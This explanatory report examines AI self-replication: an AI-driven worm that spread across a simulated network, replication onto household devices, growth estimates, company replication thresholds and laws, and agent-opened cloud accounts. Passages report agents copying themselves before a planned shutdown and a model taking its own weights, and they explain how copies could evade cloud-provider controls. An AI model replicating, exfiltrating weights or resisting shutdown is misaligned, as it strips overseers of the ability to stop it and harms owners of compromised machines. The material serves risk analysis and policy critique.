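A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks chosen by their authors, so defenders could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI agent could instead devise a new attack for each machine it encountered.

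The experiment used a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, each with at least one known type of security weakness. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. In 15 seven-day runs with no human help, it took full control of an average of 23 machines per run and started a copy of its agent on 20 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

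The worm's success came more from persistence than from skill. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. Different copies kept returning to machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over, and each tried a slightly different approach. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. A worm of this kind could therefore still break into machines whose owners had fixed every flaw known when it was released.

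Most of the 20 copies were copies in a weaker sense than Palisade's, because they included only the worm's harness and not the model. Small devices can't run the model, so the worm sent their requests to an infected machine with a suitable processor. The researchers had also written tools to help with installation, and with these the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. Without them it often got stuck, much as the agents in other experiments did.

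The worm is meant to run on stolen compute. An attacker who rents processors pays for each new copy, and the cost limits how far the copies can spread. If every copy runs on its victim's hardware, the attacker pays nothing extra. AI companies also can't intervene by refusing requests, slowing down a customer or closing an account, because the model runs from a downloaded file on someone else's machine.

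The evidence that the worm can run on captured processors is thinner than the evidence that it can spread. Guan and colleagues had 30 processors for the whole project, so in the main runs every copy sent its requests to a shared pool that the researchers provided. They tested the takeover of processors separately, and the worm set up a complete working installation, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts. Spreading and takeover have therefore each worked in a laboratory, but the seven-day runs didn't show a worm running entirely on processors it had captured. The researchers say their propagation times may be optimistic for this reason.

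The network was also easy to attack, because every machine was vulnerable and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a system for detecting intruders. The researchers wanted to isolate the worm's ability to reason about each target, and they deliberately avoided making it stealthy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that familiar measures would still block the worm's spread: repairing flaws, dividing a network into separate segments, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. Repairing flaws is less reliable against a worm that invents its attacks, but the worm still can't attack a machine that it has no route to.

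### Small models on household devices

In the Palisade and worm experiments, the open-weight models ran on powerful processors like those in data centres. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, ran several experiments to find out whether a replicating agent could do without such processors. News coverage tended to conflate these experiments.

The researchers began by showing that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them, since no single box had enough memory. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the arrangement worked, but slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, an agent would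 need more than 20 minutes to write 500 tokens, roughly a page of text. The researchers set up the model themselves, so the experiment did not test how well a model can copy itself.

In another experiment, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, the hardware included a Mac and a computer with a high-end gaming graphics card, and the agent installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, instead of copying its own.

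The experiment that came closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers started an agent on one machine and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, as 量子位 reports, seven in the remaining one. Here too, it installed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. Running without GLM-5.2, those copies would be much less capable than the agent that installed them.

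When smaller models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. The improvement required no new training, and ordinary malware can't learn from its installation problems in this way.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the agents, they told the agents to spread, and the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps. According to Saxton, the researchers themselves call these results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's criticism therefore applies more to the headlines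 than to the paper. Still, a result obtained with weakened security is weak support for a warning that the danger is months away.

### How fast such copies could spread

Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of devices infected by a small replicator would double every few days. If the doubling time is d days, one infected device becomes 2^(t/d) devices after t days, as long as there are new devices to infect and nobody removes the existing infections. With a doubling time of three days, reaching two million devices would take about nine weeks.

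Two million badly protected devices is a realistic number, since a criminal network called Kimwolf infected more than that, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that such a network could run about 133,000 copies of the divided model, but with a combined output equal to only 40 data-centre processors. Renting those processors would cost between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices in Palisade's paper. Household devices would be useful to a replicator mainly because nobody is watching them and they can't all be switched off from one place.

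Slow growth gives defenders time. If they cleaned half of all infected devices by the end of each doubling period, the total would stop growing. But they would need some way to reach the devices, and many cheap ones receive no security updates.

### The end-of-year forecast

Zhou and Freeman also forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. As of early December, the forecast is unresolved, and the closest evidence comes from a different task.

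In November, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program it calls a self-replicating genome, and counted a success only if the program's offspring could also replicate. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters (one of 27 billion and one of 31 billion). None of 18 compressed models that the researchers ran on their own hardware succeeded. These results suggest that the ability is appearing at around the size that Zhou and Freeman had in mind, but they don't settle the forecast, because writing a replicating program is a different task from finding and entering eight machines.

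Palisade's chain of copies also supports this. In May, five months before the forecast, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself through three machines, though each had a data-centre processor. It is uncertain whether a model that small can handle poor and varied hardware.

Models that fit on a single cheap device are further behind. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights in the house, and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A more capable agent might copy a model like that to other machines, but the model would be poorly suited to planning further break-ins.

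### Copying without an instruction to copy

In nearly all of these runs, a person had told the agent to spread or to copy a model. A few experiments have tested whether agents do this without being told to.

In other trials, Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down. Some agents copied themselves to another machine before continuing the task. Air and colleagues review similar findings from other groups. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

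These researchers designed their experiments to elicit the behaviour, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary use. The models needed only an instruction and a way into other machines to spread, not a wish to survive. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as measured ability rose steeply. For now, a replicating agent seems more likely to come from a person deliberately releasing one than from a model deciding to copy itself.

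### The limits of relying on cloud providers

Cloud companies can check a customer's identity, cap spending and close accounts. These controls work on agents that rent machines, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the machine or the agent broke into it. The results show that an agent skilled enough at breaking into machines could avoid these controls, but they are not evidence that identity checks or spending limits fail against agents that rent.

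Cloud companies would still have some power over stolen machines, because many of the servers that can run a large model are in their data centres. A company can disconnect one of its machines whether a customer or an intruder is using it, but it could do nothing about copies on household devices. In Palisade's chain, any of the three cloud companies could have switched off the machines it hosted. But each copy had its own weights and no longer needed the others, so copies elsewhere would have kept running. Stopping the chain would have required all three companies to notice and act, and a new copy could appear every hour or less.

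The developer of a closed model has a stronger control, because an agent stops working when the developer cuts off its access. But a closed model can start a replicating system that its developer cannot stop. In Palisade's tests, when Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a machine, it left behind a working Qwen model that would have kept running even if Anthropic had closed the account. Refusals offer only partial protection, since Opus 4.6 refused 4 of the 40 requests in those tests.

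All of these controls get weaker once a second copy exists, because someone then has to find and disable every copy. Earlier measures, such as restricting the agent's outbound access before it starts and keeping vulnerable machines out of its reach, don't depend on how quickly a provider responds. If a developer's emergency plan relies on the cloud company closing the agent's account, a reviewer should ask which machines the agent could reach without an account.

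## Replication thresholds in company policies and law

Replication thresholds require developers to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability, even if nothing has gone wrong, so developers can act before any copy is running. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote such a threshold into a safety policy in 2023 or 2024, and each had removed or demoted it by the spring of 2025. The reasons for setting these thresholds are still fairly good, and so are some of the reasons for dropping them.

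### The argument for a threshold

The original argument, from METR, concerns how well a developer can limit the harm a model might do. A developer that controls every copy knows roughly how many there are and can switch them off. Kinniment and colleagues argued that if a model can spread outside human control, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. The copies could spend money on running faster, fine-tune themselves, build better harnesses and perhaps train more capable successors. Even simple crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

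In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered a self-sustaining population of AI agents and found no decisive barrier to it growing large.

The agents would have to pay for compute or steal it. At the prices in Palisade's paper, one data-centre processor rents for about $2.50 to $4 an hour. The larger Qwen model in those experiments needs two, so one installation costs about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. If the agents rent everything, their income limits their number:

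largest number of installations = total yearly income ÷ yearly cost of one installation

Agents that together made $100 million a year could keep about 1,400 to 2,300 installations running. Each installation could run several agents at once, and smaller models would be cheaper to run. Using stolen processors would remove most of the cost, but the agents would then need to keep finding machines to break into.

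The population also has to replace the copies that people shut down, so it grows only if each copy sets up more than one new copy on average before it is shut down. Copying took less than an hour in Palisade's tests, so speed is unlikely to be the main limit. Income, suitable machines and how quickly defenders find the copies matter more.

None of these requirements looks impossible for a sufficiently capable agent. But that doesn't show that a population of agents would grow, because nobody has observed an agent earning its own running costs while people try to shut it down. METR itself later gave the threat lower priority.

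### Whether replication adds much to misuse by people

There is a good case for giving replication lower priority. An agent needs its weights to replicate. If the weights are public or stolen, people can run the same model too, and they have the advantage of being able to pass identity checks, open bank accounts and sign leases. A criminal using the model could commit almost any crime for money that a rogue agent could, and could do it sooner. Measures against theft and misuse would then deal with most of the danger, and a separate threshold for replication would add little.

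Kinniment and colleagues don't fully answer this, since criminals already cause several of the harms they list, such as ransomware attacks. Air and colleagues also accept that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a person deliberately releasing one does not.

The best reply is that people are easier to stop. A criminal who runs a thousand agents can be arrested, run out of money or lose interest, and the agents will usually stop soon afterwards. A self-sustaining population of agents has no operator to arrest and, as Air and colleagues put it, "no single off switch". It could also last long enough to benefit from software improvements that nobody anticipated when the first copy escaped.

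*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that shutting down servers stops working once an AI can replicate reliably. That claim is too strong, because each shutdown still removes the copies on that server, and enough shutdowns would shrink the population. The disagreement is about whether defenders could remove copies faster than the agents replaced them, which the laboratory experiments hardly test.

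With the models of 2026, people misusing agents probably cause more harm than agents replicating on their own would. Replication still deserves separate attention because a developer that misjudges it may be unable to correct the mistake. A threshold is useful for such risks because it makes the developer prepare before seeing any harm.

### Anthropic's trigger of 2023

The most detailed replication threshold was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to match the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate.

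Under the policy, Anthropic would measure "early signs" by testing a model on tasks that a human expert could finish in about two to eight hours. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, ranging from ordinary programming to work much closer to replication. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

Anthropic deliberately made this rule easy to trigger because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each of the five tasks, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing any given task and a 77% chance of passing at least the required three. With only one attempt at each task, its chance of passing at least three would be below 1%.

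If a model crossed the threshold before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The ASL-3 measures were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed, and a state should be able to succeed only at significant expense. Anthropic could also release the model only after outside experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Inside the company, Anthropic would monitor logs for unexpected attempts by its AI systems to act in the real world.

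Anthropic thought a model at this threshold would be unlikely to get past even simple security around its own weights, or to survive long in the real world. The test was much easier because no human was trying to stop the model. Anthropic guessed that ASL-4, the next level, would cover a model that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, but that a focused human effort could still stop.

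### From trigger to checkpoint

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the automatic trigger with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests and publish an update. It would also aim to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. The policy mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that might need similar attention.

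Anthropic explains this change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had first chosen replication as a threshold partly so that it would have one while it learned more about the possible threats. It later concluded that these abilities, at the level it had originally considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

This is consistent with what the company wrote in 2023, since it never expected a model at that level to survive in the real world. But it is a reason to raise the threshold, and Anthropic didn't do so. It never made the ability it had sketched for ASL-4, replication in the real world, a formal threshold. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to update the list of thresholds when a model reached the checkpoint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) omitted that promise from its description of the checkpoint, though the company had by then committed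 more generally to reviewing the list whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, points out that the 2024 policy also dropped the 2023 requirement for "containment", which covered both a model escaping and a person stealing it. The 2024 policy required only "security" and did not address a model taking its own weights. Defences against an outside thief may do little to stop an agent that already has legitimate access to the company's systems.

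In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed the software checkpoint. The new version, 3.0, has no replication threshold either.

| Version | Place of replication | What reaching the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | One of two grounds for ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards, with a pause in training if security is not ready |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | An example given alongside a checkpoint for software tasks | More tests, a public update and an aim to be at or near ASL-3 security |
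| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | Much the same |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Not among the thresholds, and no checkpoint | Nothing specific to replication |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Not among the thresholds | Nothing specific to replication |

Anthropic dropped replication as an automatic safety trigger in October 2024, seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6% in Palisade's replication tests. The company therefore wasn't reacting to the later rise in its models' scores. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* incorrectly argues that Anthropic took replication out of its safety triggers during the same twelve months as that rise. The article mentions the 2024 demotion but puts most weight on February 2026. The fairer criticism is that Anthropic didn't restore the threshold as evidence of the ability grew.

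### What Anthropic's current policy covers

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to covering replication. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic mainly worries that such a system could sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. An agent inside Anthropic that copied its weights out of the company could fall under this threshold, but an agent that a customer had given a cloud account, with no access to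 anything sensitive, probably would not.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, follows the same approach. The first autonomy threat it covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, and it treats weight security and agent sandboxing as ways to block the resulting harm. The July policy's plan for automated research also includes collecting logs of all critical AI development and searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. This restores some of the attention to escape that the 2024 version had lost.

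The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

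The argument about competition is reasonable, but it applies to every threshold, so it doesn't explain why replication in particular should be missing. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for safeguards at future levels of ability, and now prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make. A replication threshold could have taken that form.

The removal has limited practical effect because Anthropic already maintains ASL-3 protections for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model that crossed the 2023 replication threshold today would therefore get many of the same safeguards. However, Anthropic is no longer obliged to do more if replication becomes the larger danger.

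Anthropic can also pause releases when no threshold has been crossed. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. A voluntary pause may protect the public as much as a promised one would, but outsiders can't predict when it will start or end, and the company can lift it without breaking a commitment.

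### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories, including "model autonomy". In that category, a model was a high risk if it could do each main part of surviving and replicating but couldn't yet combine them. It was a critical risk if it could get its own weights past the security of the time, gather money or compute when given vague instructions, and adapt to obstacles with little help. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing it if that rating was critical.

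The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI would study without making them conditions for releasing a model. The tracked categories, which did set release conditions, were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Live in the Future is therefore right that OpenAI turned replication into a research topic. Air and colleagues say that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies listed replication among the tracked capabilities that required safeguards. This is accurate for the 2023 versions, but they cite OpenAI's 2025 version and Anthropic's 2024 version, and both companies had demoted replication by then.

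The cybersecurity category still partly covers replication, because breaking into well-defended systems is one of the skills that replication may require. It would not cover an agent that replicated by renting machines with money it had earned.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defined its autonomy threshold as a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added an approach based on whether a model could reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control. It proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as an early safeguard.

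All three companies therefore moved from asking whether a model could survive on its own to asking whether it could cause harm from inside the company, through research, sabotage or deception. This is sensible for closed models with well-guarded weights, which have to get past the developer before they can replicate. Open-weight models face no such barrier, so a policy written for closed models is a poor template for a company that publishes its weights.

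### A score or a judgement

A score that a company announces in advance is hard to reinterpret once a valuable model is ready for release, but tests go out of date. According to its list of policy updates, Anthropic replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks within a year, although its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first (Anthropic, 2026). The company also admits that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

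Even the meaning of the 2023 score was unclear. The main text used 50% to define the threshold, while an appendix called the same tests "warning signs" that should trigger before the model became dangerous. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* discusses this confusion and notes that a later company report applied the 50% mark to one set of five tasks. A model could pass those five tasks without crossing the threshold the policy was meant to address.

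Task length is another possible measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and gives an estimate that replication would require the ability to do tasks lasting weeks. If task length doubles every four months, the rate that Air and colleagues cite from METR, then starting from GPT-5's level in August 2025, models would reach one 40-hour working week by about the end of 2026 and four working weeks by about August 2027. This calculation is rough, and "weeks" is a vague threshold, but it shows that a threshold that seemed distant in 2025 could be close by now.

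Relying on judgement lets a company consider more evidence, but it gives more power to the people judging. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires external review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also require a review of any report, though that review need not be public. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that showing a model had not passed an earlier version of the automated research threshold had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

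Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold. A score based only on current models would have triggered the threshold later. Judgement made the company more cautious here, but the same freedom to use judgement would let a less careful company wait.

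For replication, combining a fixed threshold with judgement seems best. A company could commit to a score that automatically starts a review, then use judgement to make the safeguards stricter but not to cancel the review.

### One step or the whole process

METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation covered the whole process. A model could trigger Anthropic's 2023 test by completing only half of a set of simpler tasks, possibly long before it was able to replicate. OpenAI's first framework counted separate parts of the process as high risk and the combination as critical.

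In the RepliBench results from late 2025, the best scores were above 50% in three of the four stages. A threshold of 50% on any one stage would therefore already have been triggered, while a threshold of 50% on the full sequence probably would not have been.

A threshold for the whole replication process has fewer false alarms but leaves little time to respond. The developer needs stronger security in place by the time a model can complete every step, and Anthropic estimated in 2023 that the security for its next level would take several years of planning. A threshold for single steps gives more warning, but ordinary useful agents soon pass it. For example, many customers want agents that can start a rented server, which is also a step in replication. OpenAI's original arrangement handled this well because it called for preparation when a model had the separate skills and a halt only when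 it could combine them.

### A margin for better harnesses

A better harness can raise a model's score after testing, so in 2023 Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if improvements costing less than 1% as much as its training could bring it to that level. Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test might have four times as much effective compute by the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the level of real concern. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements in harnesses and fine-tuning that didn't depend on training a larger model.

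Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

Uncertainty about the margin is a reason to make it larger, particularly for open-weight models. A developer can test a closed model with a new harness and restrict the model if the result is alarming, but it can't withdraw published weights, and outsiders may keep improving the harness for years.

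### Ability alone, or ability with access

Kinniment and colleagues based their threshold on ability alone. Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned systems also depends on what the systems have access to. The same model could fall below the threshold when answering questions in a chat window but exceed it when running the company's research.

Including access in a threshold makes the safeguards more proportionate. A capable agent in a sandbox with no outbound access presents much less risk than the same agent with a cloud account and a budget, and treating them alike would forbid a lot of harmless work. But access can change in a minute, when a customer connects an account or an engineer opens a network route. Developers usually test ability before release and can't foresee every such change.

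Someone therefore has to repeat the assessment whenever an agent gets new access. A reviewer deciding whether an agent may buy compute can rely on the developer's finding that the model was below a threshold only if the developer tested the model with that kind of access.

### Duties in law

Laws that deal with loss of control mostly require developers to assess risks and report incidents, rather than refrain from particular acts, and let developers decide how much ability is too much.

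The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models making copies of themselves among the possible large-scale risks. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties, so the claim in Live in the Future that the Act doesn't specifically regulate self-replication is right in practice. The Act's binding duties are more general. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents.

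The code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Developers can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess loss of control, which the code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if a model meets them, so the code works as a conditional prohibition whose condition the developer chooses. The code also requires a report within five days if weights leave the developer's control in a serious security breach, explicitly including cases in which the model itself took them.

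California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Such risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

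SB 53 can make a voluntary threshold enforceable, because California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. This depends on which document contains the threshold. Anthropic writes that it handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it much more like California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under that agreement, the Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

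China's binding rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, deal mostly with content, training data and service registration. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, expanded in a 2025 revision, covers loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no legal threshold for replication.

These laws would cover some kinds of replication much better than others. If a closed model copied its own weights out of its developer's data centre, a developer that had signed the European code would have to report it within days, even if nobody was hurt. But an agent built on an open-weight model could download the model's weights and run copies on servers it had rented. Because the weights were already public, the developer might not have to report this unless the copies injured someone, deceived their developer or caused some other serious incident.

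## Cloud accounts that agents may open and pay for

The laws and company policies on replication mostly apply to model developers. Companies that rent out computers decide for themselves whether an agent may have an account. A service that Cloudflare and Stripe launched in April 2026 lets an agent open an account on a user's behalf. The agent can then start a paid subscription, register a domain (a web address) and put a program on a server where other people can use it.

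### How an agent gets an account

Cloudflare divides the process into discovery, authorisation and payment. In discovery, the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services, then picks whatever suits the user's request. The user doesn't need to know what the catalogue contains.

Authorisation requires the user to have signed in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the user sees a screen for granting the agent access to it. Otherwise, Cloudflare automatically creates a new account. It then issues a credential that the agent can use to deploy code.

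Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that lets it bill the user, so the agent never receives a card number. Stripe also sets a default spending limit of $100 a month for each provider.

A person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept the terms of service and add a payment method. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* reports that a person also decides whether to merge the agent's code into the main version of a program.

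Most of these steps can happen before the agent starts work, and Stripe recommends this in its documentation to avoid interruptions. A provider account stays linked until the user removes it. Stripe also documents an option, intended for scripts and agents, that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt. An agent that can operate Stripe's tool could presumably choose this option itself, so accepted terms are weak evidence that a person has read them.

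Stripe's attestation works much like a "sign in with Google" button, linking the new account to an existing login. This is less demanding than a know-your-customer check of identity documents. Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role, and the attestation would then be only as reliable as that platform's sign-up process. Accounts on free plans may have no payment method. Prisma, a database company in the catalogue, creates an account from the user's email address and asks for a payment method only at the first paid upgrade.

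### What the $100 limit covers

The default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, not to the total as the baker might expect. If the baker's agent enrols with five providers, for hosting, a database, email, analytics and access to an AI model, they can together charge up to $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Stripe gives a similar example in its documentation, with three providers and a combined limit of $300. Stripe now lists more than 60 providers, so an agent that enrolled with all of them could spend over $6,000 a month without exceeding any provider's limit.

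The baker can lower the total by setting limits that add up to the intended budget, but the total rises again if the agent adds a provider.

| Limits the baker sets | Most that five providers can charge a month | After the agent adds a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| None (default of $100 each) | $500 | $600 |
| $20 for each of the five, with the general limit left at $100 | $100 | $200 |
| General limit of $20 for every provider | $100 | $120 |

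A fixed total therefore also requires a limit on which providers the agent may use.

A monthly limit also does little to control how quickly the agent spends. InfoQ quotes the developer Patrick Hughes, who imagined an agent that gets stuck repeating a failed request and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill overnight. With a single provider, the default limit would stop the charges at $100, but the agent would still have used up the month's budget in one night. Hughes recommends a separate budget for each run and a way to stop the agent quickly.

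Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that in the companies' demonstration video, the user asked for an address ending in ".club" and the agent bought one ending in ".cc", a purchase well within the spending limit.

The limit does restrict how much compute an agent can rent. At the prices in Palisade's paper, $100 pays for 25 to 40 hours on one data-centre processor, or about half that on the two processors that the larger Qwen model needs. A copy of the larger model could therefore run for most of a day, but not for a month.

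The default limit has much less effect on the harm an agent's code can do to other people. Hosting a fake bank login page costs about as much as hosting a small shop's website. Sending fraudulent emails or probing other companies' servers for weaknesses can also be very cheap, and a free plan may be enough. One commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that having to register domains by hand had been holding back their ability to commit fraud, and the limit would do little to slow someone who really intended fraud.

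### Changes since the launch

Stripe has since let users set a different limit for each provider and see all their spending in one place, according to Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Users can also keep separate credentials for development and for the live product. Agents use the development credentials by default, so a mistake is less likely to damage the live product. The same update lets other platforms set up services for their own users. It also brought the number of providers to 49, and that number has grown since.

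In June, Cloudflare introduced dollar budgets for AI Gateway, a product through which customers send requests to AI models (*Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). When a budget runs out, Cloudflare blocks further requests. In November, it announced opt-in spending caps for Workers and Durable Objects and promised caps for other products soon (*Introducing Spend Management*, 2026).

Budget alerts are a much weaker control. At launch, Cloudflare suggested that users set them when raising the $100 limit. Because Cloudflare processes usage only once a day, an alert arrives the day after spending passes the threshold, and an agent could keep overspending until then. The calculation also leaves out subscription fees.

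Cloudflare is also moving towards payments that don't need a card. In August it announced Wallets, which would give agents a balance in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported that users could so far only reserve names for their wallets. It also pointed out that the planned controls limit single payments but not sequences of payments. A limit of $1 per payment would still allow a thousand $1 payments.

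In September, Cloudflare began a closed test of a system in which agents pay a small fee each time they use an online service. No person has to sign up or enter a card number, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The test is limited to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States.

### The case for letting agents open accounts

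Cloudflare and Stripe argue that agents already build software for their users, but that people were doing the remaining steps by hand. Stripe lists these steps as signing up for several services, managing keys and clicking through settings pages. According to Banna, agents now account for nearly 40% of visits to Stripe's documentation. The companies reason that if people will use agents this way regardless, the agents should have accounts designed for them.

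This is a good argument when the alternative is a shared password or card number. An agent with its user's main password can do anything the user can, and the provider may not be able to tell them apart. Many users seem to give agents too much access. Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel said most apps and agents using Stripe run on a key with full access to the account. Separate keys with narrower permissions limit the damage if one leaks.

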